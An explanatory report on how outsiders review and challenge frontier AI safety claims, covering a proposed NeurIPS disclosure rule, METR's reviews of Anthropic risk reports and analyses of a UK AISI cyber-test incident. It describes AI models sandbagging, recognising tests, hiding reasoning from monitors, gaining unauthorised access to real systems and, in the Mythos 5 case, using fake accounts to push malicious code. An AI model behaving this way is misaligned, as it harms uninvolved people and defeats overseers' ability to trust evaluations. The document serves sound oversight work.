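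As a partial remedy, STREAM lets a developer leave sensitive details out of its report if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust that body, whose statement is more credible if its contract leaves it free to criticise.

### A disclosure rule for NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, already has authors complete a checklist about whether others could reproduce their results. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed a stricter rule in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Authors who claimed that an advanced model was safe would have to disclose their evidence, publicly or in confidence, or weaken the claim.

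They argue that AI research has the wrong standards, because the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. Researchers who report an image recognition result usually release their code and use a fixed set of images. But when a company reports that outside experts found its model gave no dangerous help with weapons, it often publishes only a few paragraphs and no test protocol.

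As evidence of the need, they cite a 2025 index of AI companies' transparency, in which the average score was 40 out of 100 and no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Other research found that comparisons of attack success rates across models often rely on measurements that are not comparable. A third study found that models could give dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor tested. Anthropic's Mythos Preview came with a technical report, a risk assessment and two independent evaluations, but key sections were redacted and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results.

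This is good evidence that companies disclose too little, but it does not show how many NeurIPS papers have the same fault. Reproducing a test would also not correct every error. If a model fools the monitor that scores its answers, a second run with the same monitor will probably give the same wrong result, so someone would have to read the answers.

The rule would apply to papers about models trained with more computation than the thresholds in European or Californian law. It would also apply to any paper that tests for certain dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons or carrying out cyberattacks without human help, whatever the paper finds. A benchmark score would count as a safety claim only if the authors used it to argue that a model was below a danger threshold, had adequate safeguards or was ready for release.

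Authors would list every such claim and attach a scope statement to each, covering four things:

- which version of the model they tested;
- whether they tested it offline, in live use or in a protected copy of the live system;
- which other parts of the system were present, such as monitoring or human oversight;
- what remains uncertain, including errors by automated graders and the chance that the model recognised the test.

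They would also place each claim in one of three disclosure tiers, which reviewers could challenge.

| Tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What they may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | By default | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a substitute, model version, and instructions for running the test again | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication would create a material risk, but confidential review is possible | The evidence, to confidential reviewers; a summary and the reasons for redactions, to the public | A strong but qualified conclusion |
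| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why nobody can review the evidence | Background only, and nothing that justifies a release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented paper to show how the controlled tier would handle dangerous material. The paper claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A confidential panel receives the prompts, the grader's instructions, the reasons for the threshold, the score on each prompt and access to the model.

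The panel publishes a statement that the evidence supports the claim within its stated scope, with three caveats. The automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8 percent of a sample of 200 prompts, and the authors had not allowed for this when they compared the score with the threshold. They had given the model no agent tools. They also had not checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised the test. Readers would learn about these weaknesses without seeing any dangerous prompts.

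The panel would have five to seven members, drawn mainly from universities and government institutes. Members would step aside from cases involving their recent collaborators or funders. Government institutes, independent evaluators and university laboratories would host the material on secure systems. In the first year, NeurIPS would only add questions to its checklist. In the second, it would test confidential review on at most five papers, which would take the panel an estimated 200 to 300 hours. From the third year, papers would carry labels showing their level of disclosure, and authors who claimed secrecy in bad faith could have their papers rejected.

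Vishwarupe and colleagues present the NeurIPS rule as an addition to benchmarks, audits and red-teaming. Benchmarks let people compare models, but they miss new dangers, and their questions can leak into training data. Audits examine a particular company or system, take weeks or months, and vary in scope and access. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, uncovers specific weaknesses. All three produce evidence, but none requires people who publish a safety claim to show how they reached it. The rule would add that requirement, but it wouldn't replace the other methods because it would produce no new evidence.

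Companies could avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies value the legitimacy of peer review, and that a company's refusal to show its evidence even to a confidential panel is itself evidence about the claim. That may persuade company researchers who want a paper at the conference, but developers mostly justify releases in their own model and risk reports, which never go through NeurIPS. A regulator or a large customer could apply the same principle to those reports by refusing to count any evidence that the developer had not let an independent reviewer examine.

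## How an outside review of a risk report is done, and what reviews have found

METR examines the safety arguments in Anthropic's risk reports together with confidential evidence, then publishes its judgement. The proposed NeurIPS panel would do roughly the same for papers. METR's five reviews, from October 2025 to November 2026, are the fullest public record of how this kind of review works.

Three of the reviews concern sabotage or misalignment, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The other two concern automated research, the danger that AI takes over scientific work, especially AI development, and speeds it up dramatically.

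| Review | What METR could see | Conclusion | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, written answers, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was very low | The models might pursue harmful aims without revealing them in their written reasoning |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible | The model might recognise the tests, and little evidence set an upper limit on its abilities |
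| May 2026, research automated by Opus 4.6 | Report, non-public supplement, material from the March review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but on other evidence | The report's own evidence was inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Best guess that the risk was low | Anthropic's methods might not detect a higher risk |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report, data on unreleased models and their training, staff interviews | Agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought an early-warning threshold had plausibly been crossed | The public wording understated how much AI was speeding up research |

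METR accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating every time, so nobody knows yet how the process would work if the reviewer thought a model was dangerous and the developer did not.

### From the developer's draft to a judgement

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in detail. Anthropic gave METR the full report and a copy with its planned redactions. It also supplied a critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy.

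METR then listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm them. METR had used a similar checklist when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's answers remain unpublished, but METR described its follow-up questions. It asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what Anthropic had done about a "deceptive AI persona" that appeared in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others on calls with staff.

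In its review, METR restated Anthropic's argument as a list of claims. The argument covered nine routes to sabotage, such as planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It made three general claims against all nine: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. A list like this lets a reviewer judge each claim separately and see where the original argument is vague. METR complained that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most, so readers could not tell what would have changed Anthropic's conclusion.

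METR graded the main claims on up to three criteria: whether Anthropic had explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It also sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion, and a critical issue probably would.

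One minor issue concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would gain little by seeming weak, because the company would then use it less and give it fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that such a model might still underperform to mislead researchers about how fast AI was improving, or to wait for a better opportunity. METR's other minor objection was that Anthropic had treated the model's vulnerability to trick prompts as a sign of limited ability, because a model that is easy to trick may still be very capable.

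The main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic relied partly on the idea that a model planning something complex would have to reason about it in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR thought this might hold for complicated plans but not for simple thoughts, such as noticing a test or favouring a harmful aim, which the model could act on without writing them down. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the overall conclusion, but METR still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and experience with earlier models.

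METR also reviewed what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the balance between secrecy and openness was reasonable, and whether any redacted passage affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. However, some of the redacted material had shaped METR's view of how far Opus 4 differed from earlier models, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that material for the public. The final report described what Anthropic had shared, as METR had asked.

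The review's recommendations included better tracking of incidents, further tests and changes to how Anthropic filters training data. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the company's argument, METR's review and the internal review together in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They described this as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

### Revisions, and two versions of each review

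Reviewers change the reports they review. An earlier draft of METR's October 2025 review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in its report and answered others in conversation. Some issues in the published review were new, so METR dropped more than the difference in totals. Readers of the final documents could not see most of these changes.

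METR dealt with this in its next two reviews by publishing two versions of each, one of the report as METR first received it and one of the revision METR expected Anthropic to publish. METR advised readers to rely on the review of the original. That is sensible, because the original shows how well a developer argues before any outside correction, and most risk reports have no outside reviewer.

METR's March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Opus 4.6, also marks issues that were resolved in private correspondence. Anthropic had scanned the model's training environments for any that rewarded seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4 percent of them, and that a basic human check had found those no more worrying than the rest. METR then downgraded the issue from significant to minor.

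One test measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiments had methodological faults and that the model was probably worse at this than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

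METR did not accept every part of the case for Opus 4.6. It was uncertain about the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment tests. Testing had already found misbehaviour that those tests missed. Many of the test scenarios were also artificial, and METR expected that models could recognise them as tests (evaluation awareness). METR also wanted stronger evidence about the limits of the model's abilities, because Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff.

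### The survey of 16 employees

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined evidence of this kind more closely. METR began work on March 6, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and delivered both versions of the review on April 27. Neither Anthropic's report nor the review covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was more capable than Opus 4.6.

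Anthropic's argument had four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore could not fully automate AI research.
3. AI research served as an early proxy for other fields, so the model could not automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so the company based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and software.

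Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had at first chosen something other than the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, though Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something else.

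METR wrote in the summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. In fact, 15 participants put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up, and one did not answer. METR classed the error as a significant issue but removed it from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

Besides the miscount, which affected one answer in 16, the question had a flaw that affected every answer. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 45 percent would have chosen the same option as one who put it at 1 percent. Even 1,000 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low. METR therefore rated the coarse options a significant issue and the small sample a minor one. It suggested adding an option for a chance below 1 percent, or letting people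 enter any percentage.

The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told employees in the introduction that it would use the survey to help rule a higher danger level in or out. The most important question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if anyone had misread the question and given an answer that implied less risk, the mistake would have stayed in the results. METR had no reason to think staff came under strong pressure to change their answers, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

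METR was sceptical of such surveys even when well designed. Its randomised trials on how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can accurately judge the effect on their own work. It was especially doubtful about employees who had spent little time with a model and had to guess how much better it would perform with improved tools.

The rest of the argument had gaps too. Anthropic had ruled out full automation, but the danger could arrive earlier. AI progress could still accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research. METR also thought automation would probably become dangerous in AI research before other fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this, and METR lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate it in depth.

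Anthropic sent METR further information, including data on how its staff used the model, benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this meaningful but still not enough. Its own tests and months of public use persuaded it that the risk was very low. The tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in the key fields, and there was no credible report of the model doing so during public use. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish it.

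### A true conclusion and a supported one

Evidence supports a conclusion if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. The staff survey was weak evidence by that standard because it could have produced the same reassuring result for a model with a 40 percent chance of replacing a researcher within three months.

This matters even when the conclusion is true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose experts think there is a 5 percent chance that a model can automate research, which would make it dangerous. Suppose also that a survey would clear 99 percent of models that cannot automate research, but also 90 percent of models that can. If the survey clears this model, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 5 to about 4.6 percent. The developer correctly reports that the model is probably safe, but the survey has added almost no evidence for that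 conclusion.

The next model is more capable, and the experts put the chance that it is dangerous at 40 percent before the survey. The same survey clears it too, which lowers their estimate only to about 38 percent. The developer can publish the same reassuring statement with the same evidence, though this model is eight times as likely to be dangerous as the first. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion is true will approve the weak survey for the first model, where it does no harm, and the developer will then have little reason to replace it before testing the second.

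Some of the evidence that persuaded METR in May came from months of public use, so it did not exist when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR also relied on public use in its March review, and wrote that it would have been less confident without several weeks of it. A company deciding whether to release a model does not yet have such evidence, and it may never have it for a model that it uses only internally.

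METR's severity scale can lead a hurried reader to miss that a report's main evidence failed. An issue counts as critical only if it makes METR disagree with the key conclusion, so this failure is rated only "significant" when other evidence supports the conclusion. The May review contains no critical issues. METR acknowledged that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had been inadequate. Its separate grades for reasoning and agreement show the difference, but a reviewer could make it clearer by stating whether the developer's evidence alone would support the conclusion.

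### Reviewing the document alone

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog post summarizing the company's 186-page document. METR reviewed two parts of that document and had very different levels of access for each.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It describes the October review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's feedback led to minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion.

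The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement that the risk was low is fragile because limited ability becomes a weaker reason for thinking models safe as they become more capable.

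Jurkovic and colleagues could judge from Anthropic's own document whether its claims were clear, whether each step followed from the last, and whether the evidence would be strong enough if accurate. They also had the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

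They could not check whether the document was accurate or complete. METR had learned about the missing survey answer, the failed scans, and the faulty side-task experiments only because Anthropic disclosed them in correspondence, so someone who read only the reports would not have known about them.

When a reviewer requests raw records, the company may find mistakes while gathering them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while assembling material for METR, the company came across a set of transcripts that this scan had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which a reviewer could not have discovered from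 the July disclosure alone. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

Document reviews are still useful because they require few resources and can catch bad reasoning. In the earlier reviews, METR found several reasoning flaws that could be found without private data, such as inferring "very low risk" from "cannot fully automate research". But when reviewers agree with a report after reading only documents, their agreement depends on the developer having reported its evidence correctly.

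### What high access added, and what readers lost

From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave METR far more information for its review of automated research. METR interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as internal data on training and forecasts for a future model. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

Anthropic's public report said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. It put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was not false, but a reader could have taken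 it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gives METR's own estimate. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. An index that combines many benchmarks gave about 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies among tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about as well.

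Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The scores of newer, unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

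Staff told METR in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, just as it had discounted the earlier survey in which staff had a low opinion of Opus 4.6. It is reassuring that METR discounted both, since one survey suggested more danger and the other less. Also, staff can work much faster while the company's models improve only a little faster, because a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a long training run.

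In May, METR warned that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it fully. By August, Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research, and the November dispute was about acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than METR's official view of the threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, she interpreted METR's findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

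The November team could test the developer's figures against underlying data and replace a vague public statement with an estimate, while Jurkovic and colleagues could say only that the evidence they had read was too weak. Access does not explain every difference between the October and November reviews, because they covered different dangers. METR agreed both times that catastrophic risk was low.

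This access came with heavier redactions, which left readers less able to check the result. In the first two reviews, METR had found that the redactions to Anthropic's reports were small and hid little that the public needed. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

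Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to know by how much. According to Brinsa, he also conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

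## Ways for outsiders to challenge a safety claim

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports at the company's invitation, and its task was to judge them. An adversarial reviewer's task is instead to show that a safety claim is wrong. This requires means such as access to the model or its transcripts, and enough standing that the developer has to answer.

Critics can ask good questions about a safety claim even when they lack the means to test it or the standing to demand an answer. cheema (2026) did so in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. Anthropic had reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of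 the effect on the model's behaviour. But cheema cannot run the experiment needed to measure it, and Anthropic has no duty to reply.

### An opposing risk case

The people who write a safety case spend their time looking for reasons to think a system is safe. Safety engineers warn of "paper safety", in which the document is used only to approve a decision without real scrutiny. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies that warning to AI and discusses a complaint by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects". It proposes collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That should help, but the developer's own staff would still decide what the evidence means.

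Clymer and colleagues proposed something closer to a trial in *Safety Cases* (2024). A second team writes a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, and whoever decides on the release considers both documents. Clymer and colleagues sort arguments for safety into four groups:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried;
- control: safeguards would stop it;
- trustworthiness: it could cause a catastrophe but would not;
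- deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge it safe.

The second team should attack whichever argument the developer relies on most. In the invented break-in test, the developer relies on an inability argument. The second team's risk case would argue that the measured success rate is already high enough for a criminal with many targets, and that a larger budget would probably raise it. The developer could answer with new runs at that budget. It could also rely on its safeguards instead, but it would need evidence that they work.

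A regulator, a company's board or a large customer could commission a risk case. The team writing it needs the same evidence as the team that wrote the safety case, or the developer can dismiss its points as uninformed. The process ends when the decision-maker chooses between the two cases and explains why.

A cheaper method is to record objections inside the safety case. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this approach on an argument that a model lacked the ability to assist cyberattacks, and proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. They found it difficult to put a number on their confidence in the argument, though the attempt could still improve it. For the invented test, the record might look like this:

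| Objection | What the developer did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Four servers never started. | Repaired them and ran those tasks again; the model solved none. | Answered |
| Two successes came from shortcuts. | Read the transcripts and lowered the score to four. | Upheld |
| The budget was too small. | Nothing yet. | Open |
| Nobody was defending the networks. | Explained that it could not build a realistic test in time. | Accepted as a remaining doubt |

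Any reader of the safety case could submit an objection, and the developer could change the objection's status but not delete it. Readers of METR's first review of Anthropic had no such record and could not see most of the changes between drafts.

### A second team, or a second reading

An evaluator or a regulator can have a second team replicate a test if the team has the model, the tasks and enough computing power. An exact replication repeats any flaw in the test's design, so a more demanding version gives the second team only the claim and lets it choose its own methods.

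*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a test in which Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams that knew nothing about the objective to investigate. Three teams found it, using methods that included searching the training data, attacking the model with prompts and examining its internal workings. The fourth team, which could only query the model, did not find it.

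One team's failure to find a flaw is therefore weak evidence that none exists. If each team had a 75 percent chance of success and they worked independently, two teams would both miss the flaw about 6 percent of the time. But four teams are too few to estimate that chance well, and teams that share tools will tend to miss the same things. Planted flaws can also be used to measure how often reviewers catch a real problem.

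Re-analyzing transcripts costs less than repeating a test because the second team doesn't have to run the model. Anyone who has the transcripts can do it, and it either confirms the original figure or corrects it. The correction can be large, as when METR roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4.

Large developers have too many transcripts for people to read, so models do most of the reading. When Anthropic searched 481 million of its transcripts for unauthorised access to outside systems, a first scan looked for signs of an internet connection. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of its own misconduct, a second search with the same model will overlook it too. An outside team should use a different company's model and read a random sample by hand, including transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

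### Published dissent

Evaluators who disagree with the developer or with each other can publish the disagreement instead of negotiating a joint statement. METR and an internal team did this with Anthropic's first sabotage report, and both endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the evidence. An evaluator's own staff can also dissent, as when Cotra went further than METR's official view on whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research.

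Dissenters need access to the evidence and the right to publish, and staff also need an employer who tolerates disagreement. Some disputes will never be resolved, but readers still learn from them which conclusions depend on a judgement that other informed people reject.

### Flaw reports and safe harbour

The other methods mostly need the developer's cooperation or an order from someone with power over the developer. Anyone with an account can find a flaw in a released model, but testing its safeguards may break the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) said that researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action. It described the companies' own access programmes as a poor substitute, partly because the companies choose who takes part.

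"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. Independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, so that the developer would not be the only one choosing who tests its models.

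In 2025 Longpre and colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that developers can more easily reproduce a flaw and decide how urgent it is. The researchers also wanted a way to pass reports on to everyone affected, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's. In software security, where the idea comes from, a report normally ends with a repair, a rejection, or publication after a deadline, often 90 days.

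Adoption has been patchy. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a legal exemption for this kind of research, partly because it thought researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published safe harbour terms for AI research in January 2026. Firms that adopt the terms agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, but the terms do not bind anyone else.

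A flaw report challenges a safety claim only if the tester shows how the flaw bears on the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its safeguards block most attempts at misuse. A single prompt that gets through once is consistent with that claim, so the tester would need stronger evidence, such as a prompt that works nine times in ten and that any criminal could copy.

### Two analyses of the Mythos 5 test runs

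In July 2026, AISI gave several models cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. It allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In 9 of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into an unrelated public software project and used fake accounts to press for approval, but a human maintainer refused.

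In its *Incident Report*, published in August, UK AISI describes no resulting harm and accepts part of the blame. Some task instructions were wrong and appeared to rule out every legitimate solution, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. However, the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the model's behaviour. They had discussed their findings with each other, and a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts.

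Anthropic replayed the transcript of the most serious run many times from different points, without a real internet connection. *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early points, but in 13 percent when the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of "momentum".

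Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, used a different method for AISI. During a long task, software condenses the model's earlier work into a summary that the model continues from. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some trials they let the model continue in a simulated environment, and in others they asked it about its situation.

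With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though the model still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the date was 2026. Every clearly bad argument they found supported simulation, the conclusion that would excuse the attack. They take this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which a model favours conclusions that let it finish its task, but they cannot confirm it without more information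 about the model's training.

A sceptic could object that because the maintainer was real, researchers might overlook a bad argument for that correct conclusion. A second team could check this by grading the arguments with the conclusions hidden.

Both analyses found that Mythos 5 rarely abandoned an attack it had begun, even when it had evidence that the targets were real. They seem to conflict on whether such evidence helps at all, since Anthropic's early edit prevented most attacks and AISI's 16 additions prevented none. Timing probably explains much of the difference, because Anthropic made its effective edit before the attack began and its later edits did little. Anthropic also changed the model's own reasoning, whereas AISI added facts to a summary.

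The analyses are less independent of each other than their agreement suggests. AISI used its own version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had released, and used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the scenarios and classify the results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had also built on Petri in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Anthropic used a Claude model to simulate the outside world in its longer replays, and it relied on automated classifiers that it could not fully check by hand.

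#### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic and AISI both found that Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, started the attack in at most 13 percent of attempts. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) also reports this result. AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 1 percent, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent and Opus 5.5 in none.

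According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' good behaviour. AISI would not confidently credit the training, because the newer models were also more likely to recognise the scenarios as alignment tests. The possibility of a test appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Models that behaved well because they suspected a test might behave worse in real use.

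The two explanations are compatible, and the existing transcripts could help separate them. Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempt in 300 runs. Even if it had voiced suspicion in 200 of them, the other 100, treated as independent, would put its true rate of attempts below about 3 percent, and voiced suspicion could not explain the gap between that and 60 percent. But a model can suspect a test without writing so, so someone would also have to build scenarios realistic enough to reduce suspicion and see whether the attacks returned.

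This was only partly an adversarial review. Anthropic had built the model, AISI had built the flawed test, and neither could compel the other to answer. AISI's October analysis also focused on the model and left out AISI's own mistakes. Separate publication was still valuable. In a joint statement, they might have reported only that newer models attack less, without mentioning that the improvement could partly be an effect of testing. Järviniemi and colleagues are now sharing the transcripts with METR, so a third team will be able to look for errors in both accounts.

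### The costs of allowing challenges

Challenging a safety claim can take months. AISI disclosed the incident within a week of discovering it, but the two analyses took almost three months. A developer that had to wait that long before every release would fall behind competitors that did not. Reviewers could instead have a short, fixed period before release to raise objections serious enough to reverse the release decision, and pursue the rest afterwards. This works only if the developer can still restrict the model later. A company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) cannot take them back, because anyone can copy them, so the period before release should be longer in that case.

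Some challengers will act in bad faith, and others will raise trivial points. A rival might file 50 objections just to delay a launch. A simple filter would require each challenger to name the claim, supply evidence, and explain how the objection, if right, would change the conclusion. The developer could then answer minor objections together and give priority to serious ones. An independent person should apply the filter, since a developer could misuse it to dismiss awkward questions. A challenger's motives matter less when others can reproduce the result.

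Reviewers who earn money or reputation by finding fault may exaggerate, or keep searching until they find something to report by chance. If a critic makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. Challengers should therefore disclose every comparison they made, including those that favoured the developer, just as developers should disclose inconvenient runs. A client can also pay a fixed fee whatever the reviewers find, and ask them for an overall judgement of the risk as well as a list of faults, both of which METR's reviews contain.

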